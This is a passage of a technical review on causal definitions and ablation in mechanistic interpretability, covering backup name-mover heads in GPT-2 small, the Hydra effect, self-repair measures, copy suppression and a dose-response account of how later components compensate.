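The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed another test, called NESS, for cases where but-for reasoning fails. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. It is close to Mackie's INUS condition, and the duplicates and the conjunctive parts all pass for the same reasons as before.

Preemption is harder for the NESS test. Billy's throw guarantees a broken bottle whatever Suzy does, so on a plain reading it is a sufficient condition and counts as a cause. In the backup network, an intact B guarantees Y in the same way. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a more careful definition based on Wright's test and states conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

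Unequal contributions are a problem for both approaches. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Jane fails the NESS test because Julie's dose is enough on its own, so no sufficient set needs Jane's. Under the modified definition, Jane's status depends on what Julie could have done instead. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her action alone would save Bob, so she is the only cause. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, saving Bob would require changing both actions, so Jane is part of a cause.

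Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's status should depend on options Julie didn't take. Researchers who ablate components face a similar problem when they choose a replacement value. Suppose one head writes 1 to the stream, another writes 0.5, and the next layer needs a total of at least 1 to produce the behaviour. Setting the larger head to 0 removes the behaviour, so that head counts as the sole cause. But if it never writes less than 0.5 on any real prompt, resampling can't remove the behaviour without also changing the smaller head, so the two count as a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn would count both heads as contributors in either case. That seems a better description of what they do, though it doesn't show how much each one matters.

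Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does supply a number. If something is a cause under the original definition, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is critical and scores 1. When the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each vote scores 1/6.

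Each duplicate scores 1/2, because Y depends on it only once the other is removed. With ten duplicates, each would score 1/10. The scores are not shares of the output, because they can add up to more than 1. The votes in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6, and the two conjunctive parts score 1 each.

The counting is ambiguous for the backup network. B is already at 0, so nothing has to change before Y depends on A, and the formula taken literally gives A a score of 1. Halpern later wrote a version for the modified definition, $1/(|X|+|W|)$, which also counts the variables held fixed and gives A a score of 1/2. Woydt and colleagues use this version, and the last column of the table shows its scores.

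| Part | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition | NESS test | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either duplicate | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause | Cause | 1/2 |
| Backup network, A | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1/2 |
| Backup network, B | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause only if being intact counts as a condition | 0 |
| Either conjunctive part | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 |
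| Either additive part (for Y = 2) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 |

### The cost of finding every cause

These definitions repair the but-for test by searching over contingencies, which takes a lot of computation. Under the modified definition, the search can change each component, hold it at its actual value, or let it respond. This gives about $3^n$ combinations for $n$ components, or about $5 \times 10^{68}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

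Even checking one proposed cause is hard in general. It requires finding a set of variables to hold fixed that reveals the dependence, then showing that no smaller cause exists. The original definition requires more work, because each contingency must also pass a test over many subsets of variables. The check is $D^P$-complete under the modified definition and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete under the original one, and computer scientists believe the second class is harder.

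Several algorithms from 2026 have raised the practical limit, though none searches the internal components of a language model. Woydt and colleagues start from the absence of the effect and work backwards through the equations to find every configuration that would produce that absence. They prove that this method finds every actual cause and nothing else. On random networks of "and" and "or" gates, it completed all 390 test cases with up to 15 variables, then ran out of memory at 16 on a machine with 32 GB. Each extra on/off variable doubles the number of configurations, so doubling the memory would allow roughly one more variable.

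Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, look for the causes of a network's predictions among its input features, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, not its internal components. Their algorithm computes bounds on the network's output for whole groups of contingencies at once, and discards a group if nothing in it could change the prediction. With a limit of three minutes per case, it found every minimal cause in all runs with up to 28 features, while brute force only reached 20. A third of its runs timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34.

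The size of the neural network hardly affected the running time, which suggests that the number of candidate causes is the main obstacle. Strobel and colleagues handled larger problems, including some with 56 features, by searching only for causes with at most eight members. But in their unrestricted searches, only 59.4% of the causes were that small. If redundancy in language models is similar, testing pairs and triples of heads will miss much of it.

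*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximate method that samples many contingencies and averages the results, rather than searching for one that reveals a dependence. Exact enumeration exceeded a one-hour limit at 17 variables. Sampling stayed within it up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and identified the right causes about 85% of the time with up to 89. However, sampling can miss a dependence that appears in only a few contingencies.

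The 144 heads of GPT-2 small are at the top of that range, and its 36,864 MLP neurons are far outside it. A researcher could instead restrict an exact search to the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, treating each as clean or corrupted. That might be feasible, but it assumes that the circuit already contains the redundant heads, which is in doubt.

### One output and the whole mechanism

All of these algorithms look for what Halpern calls actual causes, the causes of one particular event. "Smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, and neither settles whether the other is true. Interpretability researchers need to distinguish the two kinds of claim because they often run one prompt at a time and then describe the result as the model's mechanism.

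Urbaniak and colleagues give an example of a bank that checks an applicant's credit only if he is a man and turns down everyone else. Alice and Bob both have bad credit, and the bank refuses both. Bob would have got the loan if his credit had been good. Changing Alice's credit makes no difference, and neither does changing her gender alone, since the bank would then have checked her credit and refused her because it was bad. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the actual cause of her refusal.

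A correct explanation of why the bank refused Alice doesn't mention the credit check, but a description of the bank's procedure that left it out would lead to wrong predictions about Bob. Similarly, B in the backup network is not a cause of the output on prompts where A is working, but it is on any prompt where A stays off. This doesn't settle whether B is constitutively relevant, though it means that one prompt can't rule B out. A component can also be a cause on a single prompt without being much use in a general explanation, for example if an unrelated word happens to make a head promote "Mary".

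Averaging over many prompts can hide how much a head's effect varies between them. An average loss of 0.1 after ablation could mean that the head contributes a little on every prompt, or that it is indispensable on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by scoring each example separately, but their cutoff of half the examples would still exclude a unit that the model needs on 40% of prompts.

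## Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The toy backup network has a well-studied counterpart in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues came across it in 2022 while tracing how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification because the right answer is the person who receives the drink. They generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names.

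### The 26 heads

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected the ones they had already found. They found seven groups of heads that roughly carry out this procedure. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from 0.

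| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
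| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Promote "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token and induction heads both locate the first "John", but in different ways, an example of what Edelman and Gally call degeneracy. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") put about half their attention on the second "John" and pass this information on. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most strongly more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

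Most of what the S-inhibition heads pass on is a position in the sentence, though they also pass on the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Let $s_{pos}$ be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let $s_{tok}$ be 1 for the correct name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The logit difference was then close to

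$$2.31\, s_{pos} + 0.99\, s_{tok}$$

with an average error of 7% of its normal value. These two signals therefore combine almost as simply as the parts of the additive network.

If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" for a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase.

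### Knocking out the name movers

Several groups contain heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three name movers they had found, all at once, using mean ablation over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had slightly promoted "Mary" were now the main contributors. Both negative name movers suppressed "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 began to promote it.

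The eight heads labelled "backup name movers" are a mixed group. Wang and colleagues took the heads that favoured "Mary" after the knockout and kept those that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, a choice they call arbitrary. In the undamaged model, only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

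The layer numbers are another reason for doubt. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third, so the knockout cannot change their outputs. They can only seem more important afterwards because later layers or the final rescaling treat the same output differently. Only three heads, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, both resemble name movers and come late enough to respond to a loss in layer 9. Heads 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 can respond too, and may behave more like name movers after the knockout than before it.

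The eight heads clearly compensate when the name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the removal raised the heads' combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts. The starting value of 0.57 shows that the group is already active in the normal run, unlike B in the toy network, so the real case is a mixture of the additive and backup networks.

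A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative heads reproduced the normal logit difference about as well as the full circuit. Faithfulness therefore doesn't justify including the backups, and Wang and colleagues proposed completeness as a separate requirement.

They found a similar pattern in the MLP layers but did not pursue it. The model still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the later layers at once. Those layers could be backing one another up, duplicating one another, or each making a small contribution.

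### Self-repair as a quantity

The 5% drop doesn't measure the compensation, because it doesn't tell us how much the name movers were contributing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two changes caused by an ablation, the change in the logit of the correct next token and the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

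Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it brings its direct effect to about 0, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model offset 60% of the drop.

We can do the same for part A of each toy network, using Y instead of the logit and holding B fixed to measure the direct effect.

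| Network | Direct effect lost | Loss observed in Y | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Testing for self-repair reveals backup components but not duplicates, because a duplicate doesn't change when its counterpart is removed. A model could therefore be highly redundant and show no self-repair.

The measure is also a net figure. It equals the indirect effect with the sign reversed, so it includes every change in later components after the ablation, whether helpful or harmful. If ablating a head does 0.3 of harm because a later head depended on its output, and a third head makes up 0.3, the self-repair would be 0 even though the third head compensated. If the harm is greater than the compensation, the figure is negative even though the ablated head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda call this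 downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

The figure can also be positive when no other component has taken over. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the logit of "Mary" in a normal run. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads lower it less, so the output recovers some of its loss without any other head having to copy the name.

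### The Hydra effect

The name task is a narrow test on a small model, GPT-2 small. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger one, a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named it the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they admit the match is loose because sometimes only one head becomes more important.

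McGrath and colleagues tested factual recall with 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset that pairs a subject with a relation, such as the baseball player Honus Wagner and "professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention layer at a time at the last position of the prompt, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts and averaging the results. They measured the logit of the token with the highest probability in the intact model.

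They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect, because ablation could also disrupt later layers that used the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. In their worked examples, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased substantially after they ablated an earlier attention layer, such as layer 18, while the direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed.

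To measure the response across all prompts, they added up the changes in direct effect over every later layer:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(\text{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_l^{\text{normal}}\right)$$

The logits are a sum of the layers' direct effects, so this quantity equals self-repair, apart from any change in the final rescaling. For layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle attention layer that added 1 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. On average, compensation was incomplete for every layer after the 13th.

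Compensation was most closely related to a layer's direct effect at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance between prompts. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not the share of the loss that later layers restored. The early layers had little direct effect to restore, because ablating them affected the output almost entirely through later components. The last layers had few components after them that could compensate.

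Some of the compensation came from MLP layers late in the model. In a normal run, many of these reduce the logit of the most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer that promotes the token is missing, the MLP layers reduce the logit less. If an attention layer adds 2 to a logit and a later MLP layer removes half of that, the net contribution is 1. Ablating the attention layer therefore lowers the logit by 1 instead of 2. The self-repair is 1, and it comes entirely from the MLP layer no longer subtracting 1.

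McGrath and colleagues describe the two arrangements with the equation $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$:

- Self-repair: $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is ablated, so $y$ stays at $u$.
- Erasure: $f = -x$, so $y$ stays at 0 whatever happens to $x$.

If $u = 1$, then $x$ has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0 in both arrangements, so the formula for self-repair gives 1 for both. But under complete erasure, $x$ never influenced the output, so there was no influence for another part to restore. A researcher has to distinguish the two by looking at $f$ in the normal run, where it is 0 in a backup and −1 under erasure.

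Attention layers accounted for a larger share of the compensation when an early layer was ablated. By layer 23, where the relationship was strongest, nearly all of the response came from erasure in the MLP layers. The image of new heads growing therefore fits the earlier ablations better than those with the strongest relationship.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout or anything similar, and they say that the compensation they found in it disproves this hypothesis. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but dropout may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small.

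McGrath and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiment. They studied whole attention layers and did not establish which heads within a layer respond to the ablation, or whether the same heads respond on different prompts. They also measured only direct effects on the output, so layer 20 may have replaced the ablated layer's contribution to the logit without replacing other information that later layers would have used.

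"The Hydra Effect" also discusses whether the output should be attributed to the attention layer that normally produces it or to the components that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggests that Halpern's work on actual causes might help. His modified definition settles the question for the toy backup network, but the answer is less clear for components that contribute whether or not the main component is removed, as the backups in GPT-2 small do.

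Rushing and Nanda later ablated individual heads instead of layers, using text similar to the models' training data. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair, again incomplete, in the later layers of models of several sizes and families, so the Hydra effect is not limited to factual recall or drastic ablations.

An average such as 70% is a poor guide to any single prompt, however, because the amount of compensation varies widely. For the same head, the rest of the model could make up almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where ablating the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating it.

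### A search for backups in a task about living things

Although compensation is common, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup circuit in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* and did not find one. They studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a living thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a noun like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with one like "storm". Their measure was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

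They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In each model they ranked the connections between components with EAP-IG, a scoring method based on integrated gradients. They then took the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the behaviour when they patched clean activations into a corrupted run. This set contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

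Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup by deleting the whole circuit from each model's graph of connections and running the same search on what was left. On a scale where 1 matches the full model's behaviour and 0 matches the corrupted run, the best new circuit scored 0.000433 in GPT-2 small and lower in the other three models. When they instead deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections and searched again, the best scores were between 0.016 and 0.056.

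Corrupting those 20 connections in the otherwise intact model brought the score below 0.1 in every case, while corrupting any other set of 20 that the study tried left it at 0.58 or higher. The smaller effect of corrupting the other sets could mean that the model compensated for their loss, or that those connections contributed little to begin with.

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the models have no strong, compact backup for this behaviour. They caution that redundancy could still be distributed over a much larger set of connections, or appear only with a different dataset or a different measure of the behaviour.

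Another reason the search could have missed backups like the ones in GPT-2 small's name circuit is that it looked for a second circuit able to do the whole task. The backup name movers replace only the last step, and presumably rely on the same S-inhibition heads as the name movers do. If Wang and colleagues had removed those heads too, the backups would probably have lacked the information needed to distinguish the two names. The animacy circuits also include early steps. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-ranked, and without it later components may receive too little information about the verb for any backup to work.

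The other reason is the choice of replacement value. Punzo and colleagues used activations from the paired sentence, which calls for the opposite kind of noun, so a deleted connection still carried a signal for the wrong answer. A backup that turns on when another component stops contributing may not turn on when that component promotes the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used average activations, which removed the name without inserting a different one.

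The animacy result is good evidence against an independent second circuit of modest size, but only weak evidence against backups for single steps. GPT-2 small appears in both studies, so the same model can have backups for one task and no compact second circuit for another. To find out whether the animacy circuits have backups like the name circuit's, researchers would have to remove one group of components at a time, using a replacement that favours neither kind of noun, and then measure the direct effects of the remaining components.

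## Why other components compensate after an ablation

An ablation doesn't change the weights of later components, so explaining self-repair requires knowing what signal they normally receive from the ablated component and how they behave without it. A later component might be inactive until the signal disappears, as B is in the backup network, or it might have been responding to the signal all along.

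### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit, is active even when nothing has been ablated. McDougall and colleagues found that it does much the same job on ordinary text, which they call copy suppression. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

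The behaviour is visible in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except suppress predicted tokens that appear in the context, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output probabilities.

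Removing the name movers removes the prediction of "Mary" that head 10.7 reacts to, which is why the head then lowers the logit less. To calculate the negative heads' 39% share of the self-repair, McDougall and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later head on the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

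The 39% is a share of a net total, because some heads may do worse after the ablation and subtract from the sum.

One copy suppression head can also compensate for the loss of another. Head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, which leaves less for the other negative head, 11.10, to suppress. Ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more, so in this case the compensation lowers the logit instead of raising it.

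The backup name movers work differently. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. Most of the backup heads do not depend much on the direction in the stream that raises the logit for "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the change that reached them, these heads responded much as before. They must be reading something else that the name movers write, which the study did not identify.

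Copy suppression also requires the predicted token to appear in the prompt. In the factual prompts that revealed the Hydra effect, the answer is usually a word the prompt doesn't contain, such as the name of a sport, so something else must explain the compensation there.

It is less clear why a model would learn copy suppression. One suggestion is that it prevents overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. If the head exists to prevent overconfidence, self-repair is a side effect of calibration. McDougall and colleagues treat this explanation as one of several speculative theories, and the calibration result could be incidental.

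### Rescaling before the unembedding

When Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. No heads come after these, and neither does an MLP layer, because the heads and the MLP in each layer of that model read the same stream in parallel. Only the normalisation step, which rescales the stream just before the unembedding, could respond.

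Let $S$ be the factor that the model divides the stream by in the normal run, and $S'$ the factor after the ablation. The logit of the correct token then changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. The factor is proportional to the length of the stream vector. A head that strongly promotes the correct token tends to point the same way as much of the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides everything that remains by a smaller number.

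Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is 0.29, although no other component has changed its output.

The type of ablation also matters. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the factor shrank on 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct logit even when that head had been promoting it.

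Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, with each token's figure capped between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever the repair is incomplete. They recommend treating the estimate as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

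Rescaling affects a logit difference less than it affects a single logit. With the same ratio of 1.02, a logit difference of 3.56 would rise by only 0.07, which would explain little of the compensation in the name task. Rescaling can, however, account for over half of the repair of a single large logit. Freezing the rescaling factor at its normal value, as McGrath and colleagues did, removes this effect in both cases.

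### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the likely token, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that token is ablated. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the compensation lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit even before the ablation, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasing neuron.

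A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most restored at least 10% of one late head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The main contributors varied from token to token. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

The response to an ablation extends beyond a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel. If so, looking only at the neurons that helped most would overstate how concentrated the repair is, because it leaves out the neurons that made things worse.

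### The case against a single cause

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation, because rescaling, erasing neurons, copy suppression and backup heads all contribute, and the amount of repair varies widely from token to token. They had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious when the result for normalisation showed that self-repair can follow from the arithmetic of an ablation. Ablations can also create combinations of activations that the model was not trained to handle.

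The iterative inference hypothesis offers a speculative explanation of why some components might take over from others. On this hypothesis, each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name. The first one to detect that a name needs copying copies it, and perhaps also signals that the copying is done. If we ablate that head, the name still needs copying, so a later head copies it.

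Two observations about the backup heads from the name task support this. They sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, and they began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. The name movers and the backup heads therefore seem to respond to a shared signal, which the name movers change before the backup heads read it.

They also found heads that repress themselves. Adding the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the stream that the head reads made its direct effect smaller, as expected if the output included a signal that the job was done. However, anecdotal evidence suggests that induction heads and previous-token heads don't have replacements. The hypothesis may therefore apply to simple jobs that several layers can do, but not to the steps that later parts of a circuit depend on.

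### Varying the signal by degrees

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. An ablation measures a later component's response with a signal and without it. These two measurements can't distinguish a component that switches on when the signal is lost from one that responds in proportion to the signal's strength, so Ahmad et al. changed the signal in steps.

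Their task was to classify a statement as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the average logit of the correct answer's tokens, such as " True" and "true", minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

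In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement reduced the measure by 53% to 57%.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m$ and their difference is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value $v$, the dose is

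$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false.

For example, suppose a core neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then $m = 2$, $\Delta = -2$, and the dose on the true statement is $v - 2$. Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, so the dose is −2. This pushes the neuron further towards "false" than a false statement does, rather than removing the signal.

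Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be large when the two activations in a pair are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. In this study, the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. With resampling from a balanced set, the dose is usually near 1 or −1, depending on whether the substitute activation comes from a statement of the same class.

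### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues next measured what later components contribute at each dose, using individual neurons and directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers as the units. They held the core at a given dose and replaced one unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the opposite dose. The unit's contribution, $E$, is the resulting drop in the measure. It is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

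They propose that between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and $\gamma$ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. A unit with a positive $\gamma$ is called a relay, because it contributes more as the core's signal gets stronger, and one with a negative $\gamma$ is called a counterweight. True and false statements have separate values of "own" but share one $\gamma$.

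Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is a counterweight that promotes tokens meaning "false". On true statements, the fitted line is $E = -0.404 - 0.399\lambda$.

| Dose | Contribution on the fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (partner's activation) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the normal run, the neuron lowers the measure by about 0.8. On the straight line, this effect shrinks to about 0.4 when the core carries no signal, and to almost zero when the core takes the partner's activation. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would credit the neuron with nearly 0.8 of self-repair. But within the range of normal activations, the neuron mostly stops opposing the correct verdict and barely supports it. At more extreme doses, it does support the original verdict,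 and the straight line no longer fits.

### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that come late enough to read the core's output. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The test covers only the slope, so the 68 include some units that a straight line fits poorly. The result is therefore good evidence that most of these units respond to the core, but weaker evidence that they all respond in proportion to it.

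The better evidence for proportionality comes from doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% of the variance in contributions measured at 0.5 and −0.5 in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. Units with the largest responses count more toward these percentages.

A sudden switch shared by all prompts would not usually produce this result. However, the new doses lie between the old ones, so many smooth curves would predict the results at those doses well. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted them more accurately than the fitted lines did, which means there is some real curvature. The fits also use averages over hundreds of pairs, so a unit that switched on at a different dose for each pair could still appear to change gradually.

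The weights partly predict which units will respond most. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the directions each later unit reads, and scored the match against 2,000 randomly chosen readers in the same layer. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The score doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative. It also predicts a unit's normal contribution about as well as it predicts the slope, so it isn't a specific test for compensation.

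Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked, and it could not have reversed the sign of a contribution. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda, because deleting an activation usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with its partner's may not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that ablations that delete a component still need a control for rescaling. So even on their evidence, a deletion can produce self-repair in more than one way.

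They also suggest that uncontrolled doses caused some of the apparent noise in earlier studies. This is plausible for tasks with two matched classes, but harder to apply to Rushing and Nanda's experiments on ordinary text, where there are no partner prompts and the dose is undefined until someone chooses a contrast.

The evidence for the law is also narrow. The main experiments used one task and measured the answer at a single token. The 81 units all have output weights that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. Beyond a dose of −1, most units' responses level off, and only ten of the 68 still follow their lines.

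### The name-mover heads again

To check the method on a different task, Ahmad and colleagues applied it to the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. The core was the pair of name movers in layer 9, and the partner prompt swapped the two names. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them had a roughly linear response with a reliable slope, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest.

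The other negative head, 11.10, did not seem to fit at first because its response was curved. Setting head 10.7 along with the core made the response straight, which agrees with the earlier finding that 11.10 responds to what 10.7 has already suppressed.

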